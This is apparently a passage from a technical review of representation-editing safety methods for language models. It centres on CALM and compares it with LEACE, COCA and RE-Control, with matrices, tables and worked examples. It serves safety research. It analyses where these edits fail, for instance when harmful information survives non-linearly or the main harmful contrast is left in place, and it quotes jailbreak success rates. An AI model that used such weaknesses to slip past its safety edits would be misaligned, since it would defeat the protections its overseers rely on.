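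The idea is older than language models. *Quantification of Differential Information using Matrix Pencil* (2020) describes it for two classes of signals. After whitening by the first class, any direction in which the second class has unusual variance must reflect a difference between the two. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) solves the same kind of equation for models that take images and text, with malicious inputs in the numerator and benign ones in the denominator.

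CALM's denominator includes the harmful answers, which limits the ratio λ. If 40% of the answers are harmful, λ can't exceed 1/0.4 = 2.5, and it reaches this limit only when the other answers don't vary along the direction.

As a result, the SVD ranks a direction that distinguishes harmful answers from each other above one that distinguishes them from harmless answers. Suppose a direction separates the sets perfectly, with every harmful answer at +*c*, every refusal at −*c* and every ordinary answer at 0. Whitening makes the overall average of the squares equal to 1, so $0.8c^2 = 1$, and the harmful answers and the refusals both get a ratio of $c^2 = 1.25$. A direction with bomb making at one end, identity theft at the other and everything else at 0 gets a ratio of 2.5. Real data will fall between these extremes, but CALM has no step that would reverse this ranking.

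### Does whitening suit language models?

Early evidence favoured whitening. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) whitened sentence vectors from BERT, a 2018 language model, and related models, then tested how well distances between the vectors matched human ratings of sentence similarity. Whitening raised the average score over seven tests from 62.97 to 67.77 for BERT and from 59.53 to 67.17 for RoBERTa, though both models did worse on one of the seven. *Kernel-Whitening* (2022) used a non-linear variant to stop classifiers from relying on accidental patterns in their training data. It did better than competing methods on both familiar data and data from new sources.

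Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) later got worse results in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*. They trained simple classifiers on sentence vectors from eight models and seven datasets, with and without whitening. Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 comparisons. The average drop was about 3 points for BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and 15 points for Llama 2 (from 81.39% to 66.40%), whose vectors have 4,096. On similarity ratings, whitening helped BERT and Llama but hurt several models fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors.

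CALM's task is closer to classification, because it needs to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Whitening is reversible, so it shouldn't destroy the information that a linear classifier needs. It must instead have made that information harder to learn, and sampling noise is a likely reason. The Llama 2 vectors lost about 28 points on two datasets with 3,777 and 5,956 sentences, and 10 or 11 points on the three with just over 10,000. The smallest dataset, with 1,513 sentences, doesn't fit the pattern and lost only 5 points. The three largest datasets have about as many examples as CALM's collection, and their vectors have the same number of dimensions as those from Llama 3.

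There is better evidence for the underlying idea of comparing one class with the others. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, look for directions in which a target concept varies a lot and other concepts vary little, but they subtract instead of dividing:

$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{others}}$$

Each *S* is a matrix of the average squares and products of deviations from a common centre, and *r* sets the weight given to the other concepts. Xenos and colleagues get a steering vector by projecting the difference between the target's mean and the common centre onto the subspace spanned by the top eigenvectors of *A*.

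In one test, about 90% of the examples were deliberately drawn from a single topic to create a misleading pattern. The plain difference of means then pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and its steering score dropped from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543. The full method also beat six other steering methods on all twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of task. These experiments added concepts in middle layers and didn't remove harmful ones, so they support only the general approach of comparing classes.

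### Ten thousand answers, four thousand dimensions

Whitening depends on an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ, which for Llama 3 has about 8.4 million distinct entries. According to *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021), a reliable estimate usually requires far more samples than dimensions. CALM has 4,096 dimensions and about 10,000 answers, so the ratio γ of dimensions to answers is about 0.41.

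A standard result from random matrix theory shows how much this matters. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction. The variances in the sample will still spread out between two limits, which also appear in *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal* (2026):

$$(1 - \sqrt{\gamma})^2 = 0.13 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1 + \sqrt{\gamma})^2 = 2.69$$

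Whitening rescales the directions as if these chance differences were real. It stretches the direction with the smallest sample variance by a factor of 2.8 and shrinks the one with the largest to 0.6 of its length. On new text, whose true variance is equal in every direction, the first direction would look more than four times as wide as the second. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) warns of a similar problem with word vectors, where multiplying by the inverse of very small singular values makes the calculation numerically unstable.

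The error carries over to the harmful directions. *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (2026) derives a limit on the angle between the estimated and true directions in this kind of problem, but the limit is guaranteed only when the error in the whitening step is below 1. Here the error is 2.69 − 1 = 1.69, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Bringing the error below 1 would take about 24,000 answers.

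The effect on the ranking could be severe. Suppose that harmful answers didn't differ from the others at all, so that no harmful direction existed. With *a* for the share of harmful answers and γ as before, the largest ratio that chance alone would produce is about

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{a}\left(\sqrt{a(1-\gamma)} + \sqrt{\gamma(1-a)}\right)^2$$

For *a* = 0.4 and γ = 0.41, this comes to 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.5 and far above the value of 1.25 for a direction that perfectly separates harmful answers from refusals. With so many dimensions, it is easy to find a direction along which 4,000 particular answers happen to vary while the other 6,000 hardly do.

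This is a worst case, and CALM may well avoid it. Belo and colleagues mention an iterative algorithm that approximates *W*. If it stops after a few steps, it stretches the weakest directions less, which limits the noise. They also mention a million token vectors in connection with whitening. If both whitening and SVD used a million independent vectors, the formula would give a ratio of only 1.16, but tokens from the same answer are far from independent, and the method section describes one vector per answer. An easy check would be to compute the ratio on answers left out of the calculation, where a direction that reflects only noise would have a ratio of about 1.

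In preliminary tests on other models, Belo and colleagues found unstable SVDs or unusually high perplexity, and they name the number of examples as a likely cause. They also tried to estimate how many dimensions the concepts occupy, using a method called Isomap, but got no useful result. More examples would help, as would whitening only the few hundred strongest directions or adding a small constant to every variance before inverting it. Xenos and colleagues use subtraction instead of an inverse, so a direction with a tiny variance can't produce a large difference, but they warn that their matrices also become unreliable when there are very few examples.

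### Averaged answers and single tokens

CALM finds its directions using token states averaged over each answer, but removes them from the states of single tokens, which vary far more. If the tokens of a 100-token answer varied independently along some direction, averaging would cut the standard deviation to a tenth. Whitening based on the averages would then scale that direction so that the averages had a standard deviation of 1 and single tokens had a standard deviation of 10.

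The averages can vary little along a direction that carries a lot of information about individual words. If harmful answers differ slightly along that direction, an SVD of the averages might select it, and the edit would then delete the information about words too. The risk is greatest in the last layer, where the state directly determines the next token.

The mismatch between averaging over tokens and editing single ones doesn't always cause problems in practice. Xenos and colleagues' method has the same mismatch and works well, although it adds a vector in a middle layer. Belo and colleagues plotted how strongly each token of two harmful answers aligned with their directions. In a plan for a terrorist attack, alignment with one bomb-related direction spiked at the word "bomb". These are only two answers, but they suggest that at least some of the directions respond to the right words.

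### Mislabelled answers

People often disagree about what is harmful, so a useful method should tolerate some wrong labels. ProFS tolerates them well. Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in a growing share of their 500 pairs and compared ProFS with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the toxicity of GPT-2 medium after each method. The unedited model scored 48.00.

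| Share of pairs swapped | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.61 | 26.83 |
| 10% | 42.08 | 26.50 |
| 30% | 45.84 | 26.81 |
| 50% | 51.40 | 28.15 |

With half the labels wrong, DPO made the model slightly more toxic than before, while ProFS worked almost as well as with perfect labels. This is because ProFS decomposes the differences $t_i = x_{\text{toxic}} - x_{\text{non-toxic}}$, and its directions depend only on the sum of the products $t_i t_i^\top$. Swapping a pair's labels turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$, which leaves the product unchanged. The frequent-word direction does come from the texts labelled non-toxic, but toxic and non-toxic texts have almost the same mean direction. ProFS would work even with every label reversed, because it removes the whole line along which paired texts differ and so needs only the correct pairing.

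CALM doesn't have this protection, because it never subtracts one answer in a pair from the other. A wrong label puts a refusal into the harmful set and a harmful answer into the harmless set. If a share *p* of the pairs has swapped labels, the matrix for the harmful set becomes, on average,

$$S_h' = (1 - p)\,S_h + p\,S_r$$

where $S_r$ is the matrix for the refusals. Whitening and the ordinary mean stay the same, since neither depends on which answer in a pair is the harmful one. A few errors do little damage. With 10% of labels wrong, a direction with a ratio of 2.0 for harmful answers and 0.4 for refusals drops to 1.84, which probably keeps it near the top. At 50%, however, the two sets have the same matrix, and CALM would remove the very directions that it had also identified as harmless. Belo and colleagues don't report a test with swapped labels. It may not matter much for LLM-LAT,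 where complying and refusing are fairly easy to tell apart, but it would for a subtler concept such as bias.

Even when every label is right, separate decompositions can rank the same direction highly in both sets. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the subspaces that different prompts activate in the later layers of several models. Two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with a set of mathematics problems, and the study found no evidence of a distinct harmful subspace. It used prompts without whitening, so it doesn't test CALM's directions. But it suggests that the strongest directions in harmful text are often the strongest directions in text in general, which is a good reason to divide by the overall variance, as CALM does, or to subtract pairs, as ProFS does.

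### Reading the axes

Belo and colleagues present the directions as concepts that people can read. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, they computed five directions from harmful answers (C1 to C5) and five from harmless ones (C6 to C10). They labeled each direction by hand after reading the ten answers most aligned with it. The table splits each label into the type of refusal and the rest.

| Axis | Type of refusal | Rest of the label |
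|---|---|---|
| C1 | Weak | Harmful details |
| C2 | None | Detailed plans for hacking |
| C3 | Weak | Fraud, hate speech |
| C4 | None | Plans for violent crimes |
| C5 | None | Identity theft, bomb making |
| C6 | Ethical | Legal help |
| C7 | Moral, strong | (nothing more) |
| C8 | Moral | Some mild guidance |
| C9 | Not mentioned | Empathy and help in a crisis |
| C10 | Ethical and legal | Redirects the user |

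Most of the harmful axes have a recognisable subject, which directions made of pure noise should lack. But hardly any of them represents a single concept. All five harmful labels combine a subject or level of detail with a degree of refusal, and the harmless labels describe ways of refusing that seem hard to tell apart. Each label is also based on only ten answers, and Belo and colleagues mention no check by a second reader.

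C5 is the most unusual of the ten directions, because tokens about identity theft had positive values on it and tokens about bomb making had negative ones. Belo and colleagues conclude that one direction can represent at least two concepts. The ratio λ may explain this, because an axis with different crimes at its two ends spreads the harmful answers as widely as possible. In SVD, *v* and −*v* are also equally good solutions, so the method does not ensure that a higher value on an axis means more harmful.

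A monitor that flagged only high values on C5 would catch identity theft but miss bombs, which lie at the other end of the axis. This matters less for the edit, because setting the coordinate to zero removes both ends. The edit also depends only on the subspace that the harmful directions span, so a poor label or a different choice of axes within that subspace would not change the model's answers.

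Belo and colleagues also describe C1 as a general harmful axis that represents the mean of the harmful answers. This would be a safe assumption for unwhitened vectors. In GPT-2, Uppaal and colleagues found an almost perfect overlap between the mean and the first singular vector, and *Discriminant analysis based on projection onto generalized difference subspace* (2019) uses the same approximation to simplify its formulas. The approximation holds because the mean is normally much larger than the variation around it, but whitening removes that difference in size. The mean of the harmful answers can contribute at most 1.25 to a ratio that may reach 2.5. C1 could still be the mean, but checking this requires comparing the two vectors.

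Assigning a separate direction to each kind of harm may also exaggerate how differently models represent them. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a linear classifier for each of many kinds of harm and compared the resulting directions. In all but one layer of the main model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length, so the classifiers mostly detected the same thing. That direction may provide most of the information needed to decide whether an answer is harmful, though the remainder could still distinguish bombs from fraud. CALM's SVD always returns as many perpendicular directions as the user requests, whether or not the model represents that many kinds of harm.

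## Removing the directions during generation

Once CALM has the mean μ, the whitening matrix *W* and a set of harmful directions, it removes those directions with only a few matrix multiplications per token.

### The steps for each token

Write *Q* for a rotation whose rows are the new axes, the first *K* of them harmful. Starting from the last-layer state *x*, Belo and colleagues give these steps:

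1. Subtract the mean, which gives $x - \mu$.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by *W*.
3. Rotate it by multiplying by *Q*. The first *K* coordinates now measure the harmful directions.
4. Set those *K* coordinates to zero. This is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix *P* with *K* zeros and otherwise ones.
5. Reverse the rotation with $Q^{-1}$.
6. Reverse the whitening with $W^{-1}$.
7. Add μ again and pass the result on, so that the model can compute its next-token probabilities.

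As a formula:

$$\tilde{x} = W^{-1}Q^{-1}PQW(x - \mu) + \mu$$

The reversals are needed because the output head works only with vectors in the model's original coordinates.

Much of this cancels out. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, and setting *K* coordinates to zero is the same as subtracting them. So $Q^{-1}PQ = I - VV^\top$, where the columns of *V* are the *K* removed axes. Substituting this gives

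$$\tilde{x} = x - W^{-1}VV^\top W(x - \mu)$$

The matrix $W^{-1}VV^\top W$ is the Π used earlier to write the edit as a new output head. The product $V^\top W(x - \mu)$ is a list of *K* harm scores, each measuring how many standard deviations the state lies from the mean along one removed axis. Multiplying these scores by $W^{-1}V$ gives the vector to subtract.

After the edit, all *K* scores are zero, so applying it again would change nothing. But a score of zero only means that the state matches the average of CALM's example answers, about 40% of which are harmful. If harmful answers lie on one side of an axis and refusals on the other, the edit also pulls a state that would have led to a refusal back to the middle.

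### A worked example

Suppose the last-layer state has only two numbers, with μ = 0 and one harmful direction:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad x = (4,\ 1)$$

Whitening turns *x* into (2, 1). The harm score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Reversing the whitening doubles the first number and gives the edited state, (1.6, −0.6). The rotation isn't needed here because there is only one direction to remove.

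Now give the model a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Row of output head | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful word | (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Safe word | (0.5, −1) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Function word | (1, 0) | 4 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The harmful word drops from the most likely token to the least likely, as intended. But the logit of the function word (say, "the") also falls, from 4 to 1.6. Its probability still rises because the harmful word fell further, but it goes from 20 times as likely as the safe word to 1.2 times as likely. If "the" were the correct next word, the edited model would often write something else.

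The function word's logit falls because it is correlated with the harm score. With a whitening matrix *W*, the covariance between the logit of a token *w* and the *K* scores is $e_w^\top W^{-1}V$, so the edit can be written as

$$\text{change in logit} = -\,\text{Cov}(\text{logit},\ \text{scores}) \cdot \text{scores}$$

This is the same as fitting a linear regression of each logit on the harm scores and subtracting the prediction. A logit that is uncorrelated with the scores stays where it was. In the example, the correlation with the harm score is 0.89 for the harmful word, −0.14 for the safe word and 0.6 for the function word. The formula has no way to separate a correlation that reflects harm from one that reflects, for instance, the grammar of step-by-step instructions. (For CALM the regression is exact only for averaged answers, not for single tokens.)

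### The rotation and concept whitening

CALM's rotation comes from concept whitening, the method that Chen and colleagues built for image recognition. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, which leaves whoever designs the network free to choose the axes. Chen and colleagues choose them to line up with named concepts. They collect example images for each concept *j* and maximise

$$\sum_{j} q_j \cdot m_j$$

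over all sets of perpendicular unit vectors $q_j$, where $m_j$ is the mean of the whitened vectors for concept *j*. Images of airplanes, for example, should have high values on the airplane axis.

Concept whitening requires further training for at most one pass through the data, and the tested networks were about as accurate afterwards as before. It is meant to show what a network has learned and doesn't delete anything. An axis can respond to something simpler than the concept it is named after. In early layers, for example, the airplane axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background.

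Belo and colleagues keep the objective but replace each concept's mean with a singular vector. As a result, examples of a concept may no longer have high values on its axis, which was a useful property of the original objective.

The rotation appears to be the centre of the method, but it has little influence on the edit. Put the *K* harmful and *K* harmless directions side by side as the columns of a matrix *C*. The paper describes *Q* as the nearest set of perpendicular unit vectors to these columns, which is

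$$C\,(C^\top C)^{-1/2}$$

The harmful directions are perpendicular to each other because they come from the same SVD, and the harmless directions are also perpendicular to each other. If every harmful direction were also perpendicular to every harmless one, the formula would return *C* unchanged, and the edit would just delete the harmful directions. The rotation has an effect only if the two groups overlap, in which case it turns them away from each other.

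If one harmful direction *h* and one harmless direction *r* are 60° apart, the formula turns each by 15° to make them perpendicular. CALM then removes the turned version of *h*. This deletes only 6.7% of the component along *r*, whereas removing *h* itself would delete 25%, but it also leaves 6.7% of the component along *h*. If *h* and *r* lie on almost the same line, each turns by nearly 45°, and about half of what they share survives. With larger *K*, the formula treats each overlapping pair the same way, so the rotation is a compromise between removing harmful directions and protecting harmless ones.

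#### CALM without the rotation

Belo and colleagues also tested a version of CALM that omits the rotation and deletes the harmful singular vectors directly. The table gives the perplexity of harmless answers, which should stay close to the unedited model's.

| Model | Unedited | *K* = 1, rotated | *K* = 1, not rotated | *K* = 10, rotated | *K* = 10, not rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretrained | 5.25 | 5.86 | 6.91 | 7.64 | 121.62 |
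| Llama 3, instruct | 3.90 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 4.76 | 4.81 |
| Llama 3, abliterated | 5.47 | 5.48 | 6.73 | 9.32 | over 150 |
| Phi-3, instruct | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.61 | 2.81 |
| Phi-3, abliterated | 9.32 | 9.64 | 10.89 | 13.72 | 14.82 |
| Gemma 2, pretrained | 4.35 | 5.37 | over 150 | over 150 | over 150 |
| Gemma 2, instruct | 3.66 | 5.69 | over 150 | over 150 | over 150 |
| Gemma 2, abliterated | 6.67 | 6.85 | over 150 | over 150 | over 150 |

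The rotation made little difference for both versions of Phi-3 and for the instruct version of Llama 3 (the one trained to follow instructions), as one would expect if the two groups of directions barely overlap. At *K* = 20, Phi-3 instruct did slightly better on harmless answers without the rotation (3.46 against 3.82).

The results for Gemma are harder to explain. Without the rotation, deleting a single direction ruined the model. A turn of at most 45° can prevent this only if the top harmful and harmless directions nearly coincide and what they share is essential to the model. The directions could coincide because deleting the ordinary mean leaves the means of the harmful answers and the refusals as exact opposites. If those means dominate, the top singular vectors of both sets lie on the same line, and the rotation helps Gemma by leaving about half of an essential direction in place.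 Alternatively, the search for *Q* may have stopped early, so that CALM removed axes some distance from the harmful directions. Measuring the angles between the removed axes and the singular vectors would show which explanation is correct.

#### Varying the number of harmless directions

In another experiment, Belo and colleagues kept 20 harmful directions and varied the number of harmless ones from 1 to 20. The perplexity of harmless answers stayed between 5.67 and 5.77 for Llama 3 instruct and between 4.45 and 4.55 for Phi-3. The perplexity of harmful answers hardly changed either. Any protection should grow with the number of harmless directions, because the rotation has to avoid more of them. Since it didn't, the additional harmless directions must be almost perpendicular to the harmful ones, or the overlaps must not matter for predicting text.

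For Llama 3 instruct, this result is hard to reconcile with the previous one. With 20 harmful directions and no rotation, perplexity is above 150, which the paper marks with dashes. With a single harmless direction to avoid, perplexity is about 5.7. One harmless direction can rotate only one dimension of the 20-dimensional harmful subspace, so the whole difference would have to come from one shared direction.

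The fitting also seems to vary from run to run. Two of the paper's experiments use 20 harmful and 20 harmless directions, but they report different perplexities for harmless answers. Llama 3 has 5.59 in one and 5.77 in the other, and Phi-3 has 3.82 and 4.52. These gaps are larger than the entire effect of changing the number of harmless directions. The numerical search for the rotation may be the cause, since an exact solution for *Q* would give the same edit each time, but differences in the whitening could also produce the gaps.

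### LEACE and the guarantee CALM lacks

CALM's formula has a close relative with a mathematical guarantee. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, asked how to change a set of vectors as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect a given concept in them. Their answer, least-squares concept erasure, is

$$\tilde{x} = x - W^{-1}\,P_{\text{LEACE}}\,W(x - \mu)$$

This is the CALM formula with $P_{\text{LEACE}}$ in place of $VV^\top$. (The published version uses a pseudoinverse, which also works when the data have no variance in some directions.) Both methods whiten, project and reverse the whitening, but they choose the subspace differently.

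The guarantee is called linear guardedness. A set of vectors linearly guards a label if no linear predictor using the vectors can do better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean. Equal means are enough because, under a convex measure, a linear predictor's average error is at least as large as it would be if every vector were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, all of those replacements are the same vector, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

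LEACE therefore needs to remove only the differences between class means. With two classes, such as harmful and harmless, this is one direction:

$$v_{\text{LEACE}} \propto W(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

For a concept with *k* classes, LEACE removes at most *k* − 1 directions, which it finds in a single calculation. An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats until classifiers can no longer predict the class.

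The whitened projection also makes the smallest possible edit, measured by the average squared change to the vectors, which is a good reason to whiten before projecting. In the two-number example, suppose the class means differ along (1.2, 0.8), which is *v* after reversing the whitening. An ordinary perpendicular projection would make the means equal with an average squared change of 3.08. The whitened projection also makes them equal, but with a change of only 2.08, because it accounts for the data varying more along the first coordinate.

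CALM does not guarantee that a linear classifier will fail after the edit, even on the answers used to compute CALM's directions. A guarantee would require the difference between the harmful and harmless means to lie inside the removed subspace. CALM's SVD can rank contrasts between crimes above the contrast between complying and refusing, so with *K* = 5 it could remove five directions that distinguish crimes from each other and leave the main difference between harmful and harmless answers intact. The rotation makes removing the whole difference even less likely, because it turns the removed axes away from the harmless directions and leaves part of any overlap in place.

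However, LEACE can miss directions that CALM removes. For example, suppose an axis has identity theft at one end and bomb making at the other. If the two crimes balance out, the harmful and harmless answers have the same mean on this axis, so LEACE would leave it unchanged, while CALM would delete it. Adding the LEACE direction to CALM's *K* directions, without a rotation that turns it away, would give CALM the linear guarantee for its example answers but remove one more dimension. Belo and colleagues cite LEACE as related work but don't report testing it, either alone or combined with CALM.

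#### What survives linear erasure

Linear guardedness is limited even when it holds. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that it applies to the data used to compute the edit and not automatically to new data. They also show that a concept can remain linearly readable within subgroups, using images of faces with pairs of attributes and chest X-rays. In the X-rays, a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment, is strongly associated with the diagnosis doctors are looking for. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

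The same could happen with harmful text. Suppose 80% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones are about chemistry. Suppose also that, after the edit, some coordinate is 1 higher for harmful answers and 1.67 lower for answers about chemistry. The harmful answers then average 1 − 0.8 × 1.67 = −0.33, and the harmless ones average −0.2 × 1.67 = −0.33. Because the means are equal, this coordinate doesn't help a linear classifier detect harm over the whole collection. But among chemistry answers, the harmful ones are still 1 higher. He and colleagues prove that when two labels are associated, a linear guarantee can't hold both for the whole collection and within each subgroup unless the edit also destroys the linear signal that distinguishes the subgroups.

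A non-linear classifier, such as a small neural network, can recover information that a linear one cannot. If half the harmful answers lie at −2 on some axis, half lie at +2, and the harmless answers lie at 0, the means are equal and no linear classifier can separate the two groups, but a rule that ignores the sign can. *LEACE* addresses only linear classifiers. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) found evidence that word representations encode gender non-linearly, and described non-linear erasure as "very much an open problem".

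This can matter even in the last layer because, although the output head is linear, the softmax after it isn't. Suppose a harmful word has a 1% probability in every harmless context. In harmful contexts, its logit is 3 higher half the time and 3 lower the other half, with the other logits unchanged. The average logit is the same in both kinds of context, so a linear classifier trained on this logit does no better than one that ignores it. But in harmful contexts the word's probability is about 17% half the time and 0.05% the other half, which averages about 8%. A perfect linear erasure could therefore still leave the model much more likely to write the word in harmful contexts.

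Linear erasure can also delete information needed for other tasks along with the concept, as happened to the function word above. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) builds on earlier findings of this problem. Its method, SPLINCE, keeps the linear guarantee but also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label. For a language model, the label might record whether the next token is a function word. This could protect a few important signals, but hardly one for every word in the vocabulary.

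### Is faithful removal possible at all?

*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, the 2026 conference paper that finds erasure infeasible in non-linear settings, makes a much stronger claim than LEACE's limits imply. An edit is faithful in its sense if it erases the harmful concepts and leaves the model's harmless abilities intact. The argument appears in full in the first version, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*

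Their theorem assumes that the hidden state *X* has finite variance and carries some information about a label *Z*, such as harmful or harmless. It covers any function *r*, linear or not, that makes the edited state *r*(*X*) statistically independent of *Z*. This condition is far stricter than linear guardedness because no classifier could then recover the label. The theorem states that any such *r* that isn't constant changes the states more, on average, than replacing them all with their mean. This replacement is therefore the complete erasure that changes the states least, but it also removes all other information about the prompt.

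The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a state has two independent coordinates, one for the topic and one for the label, and *r* sets the label coordinate to zero. The result is independent of the label, keeps the topic perfectly and changes the state less than replacing both coordinates with their means. The proof wrongly treats *r*(*X*) as constant once the label is known. Independence means only that *r*(*X*) has the same distribution for every label, so it can still vary with the topic. The theorem also doesn't assume non-linearity, so it would rule out the linear cases where Yang and colleagues agree that erasure works.

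If the edited state is independent of harmfulness, it can't fully preserve any feature associated with harmfulness. For example, if harmful answers mention chemicals more often than harmless ones, a state that still recorded exactly which answers mention chemicals would contain information about harmfulness. Complete erasure therefore loses some information about useful features that are associated with harmfulness. The amount lost depends on the strength of the association, and the loss needn't be total.

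#### The proposed remedy

Yang and colleagues propose changing the model so that harmfulness becomes easier to remove. Their method, COCA (concept concentration), uses GPT-4o to expand each answer in the training data into a fixed sequence: reason about the request, list the concepts involved, check whether any are unsafe, and then refuse or answer. They fine-tuned several open models on 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful examples in this form, using two methods that train small edits to a model's internal vectors. ReFT edits the hidden states, and LoFiT edits the outputs of attention heads.

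The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The middle columns show the percentage of attempts that produced an unsafe answer, for six kinds of jailbreak and for plain harmful requests. The last column is the average score on mathematics and coding tests. ACE (affine concept editing) is the tested method most similar to CALM because it is a linear edit that needs no training.

| Method | Jailbreaks (%) | Plain requests (%) | Mathematics and coding (%) |
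|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT, ordinary data | 44.3 | 6.0 | 43.3 |
| ReFT, COCA data | 22.4 | 0.7 | 43.5 |
| LoFiT, ordinary data | 44.9 | 2.5 | 43.6 |
| LoFiT, COCA data | 10.4 | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| ACE | 9.3 | 3.2 | 7.3 |

When trained on ordinary data, ReFT and LoFiT both handled plain requests well but failed on nearly half of the jailbreaks. Training on the COCA data cut these failures by half for ReFT and by three quarters for LoFiT, without lowering the test scores. The share of safe prompts that Qwen 2.5 wrongly refused also fell, from 32.8% to 21.2%. ACE resisted jailbreaks about as well as the best of these edits, but the model lost most of its ability at mathematics and coding, so a low rate of unsafe answers isn't enough to show that a linear edit worked.

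COCA's results are more convincing than the explanation for them. Yang and colleagues believe that the written reasoning gathers harmfulness into a linear subspace, which makes linear erasure more effective. But the fine-tuned model also learns to examine each request in writing before it answers, which alone could account for the improvement. Replacing the specific concepts in the training data with one generic phrase made jailbreaks succeed more often, by over 30 percentage points for two of the six kinds, but this fits either explanation. The results don't include a direct test, which would apply ACE or LEACE to the same model before and after COCA training.

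The paper's main evidence for the change in geometry is a plot that reduces hidden states from layer 16 to two dimensions. In the plot, the boundary between harmful and helpful prompts is curved before COCA, and the two groups are clearly separate after it. However, a boundary that looks curved in two dimensions may be flat in the original 4,096.

A mathematical argument also shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the covariance between the hidden state and the label is parallel to the weights of a classifier for harm. But with a yes-or-no label, this covariance is a single vector in any model, and LEACE already removes it. The argument doesn't show that the non-linear information disappears.

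Using COCA to remedy CALM's weaknesses would mean giving up CALM's main convenience, because the operator would have to fine-tune the model and the model would have to write out its reasoning before each answer.

### Running cost

CALM is cheap to run. Belo and colleagues measured the average time to generate their test answers on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card:

| Model | Without CALM (seconds) | With CALM (seconds) | Difference |
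|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3,085.67 | 3,184.00 | +3.2% |
| Phi-3 | 2,433.62 | 2,513.79 | +3.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2,655.55 | 2,582.28 | −2.8% |

The edit only adds computation, so it can't have made Gemma faster at generating a given text. The edited answers may have been shorter, or the timings may simply vary by a few percent. A 3% difference is too small to interpret reliably from one measurement per model.

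The preparation also takes little compute. For Llama 3, collecting the example states took about 5 minutes on the A100, and computing the rotation took 29 minutes on a GTX 1050 Ti, an old consumer card with 4 GB of memory.

The edit probably adds less than 3% to the computation per token. For Llama 3, the matrices *W*, *Q* and their inverses each have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so applying all four takes about 67 million multiplications per token. The model needs roughly one multiplication per weight, or 8 billion, so the edit adds less than 1% to that count. The rest of the measured difference could come from software overhead or longer answers.

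Even this is far more than necessary. In the simplified formula, the large matrices appear only in products with *V*, which has just *K* columns. Define

$$A = W^{-1}V, \qquad B = V^\top W, \qquad c = B\mu$$

The whole edit then becomes

$$\tilde{x} = x - A\,(Bx - c)$$

*A* has 4,096 rows and *K* columns, and *B* has *K* rows and 4,096 columns. With *K* = 20, they hold 163,840 numbers in total, and *c* holds another 20. At two bytes per number, this takes about a third of a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for the four square matrices. The number of multiplications per token falls by a factor of about 400, to roughly 0.002% of the multiplications the model already does.

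Folding the edit into the output head would remove even this overhead, but the edit is easier to adjust when the thin matrices are kept separate. An operator can stop removing one of the 20 axes by deleting its column of *A*, its row of *B* and its entry of *c*. Multiplying *A* by 0.5 removes only half of each harmful component.

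## Edits guided by a learned score

CALM removes the same directions from every last-layer state, whether or not the answer is likely to be harmful. Other methods compute a new edit for each state or each prompt, guided by a score for how good or safe the answer is likely to be. The score often comes from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to rate finished answers.

### RE-Control

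A reward model needs a complete answer, but an edit has to happen while the language model is still writing. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RE-Control, a method that uses a small second network, the value network, to predict the finished answer's reward from the last-layer state.

To train the value network, they let the unedited model answer many prompts, rate each answer with a reward model, and store the last-layer state at every token. Write $\hat r(x_t)$ for the prediction at token *t* and *r* for the actual reward. Training pushes the network towards

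$$\hat r(x_t) = \hat r(x_{t+1}) \ \text{ before the last token}, \qquad \hat r(x_T) = r$$

Training fits the prediction for the last state to the actual reward, and each earlier prediction to the one after it. This can take a lot of data. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, count 349,000 training prompts for one of RE-Control's two datasets. Storing the states for one answer to each prompt would take about 366 gigabytes, assuming 128 tokens per answer, 4,096 numbers per state and two bytes per number.

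During generation, the edit *u* starts at zero, and the method repeats this update a set number of times for each token:

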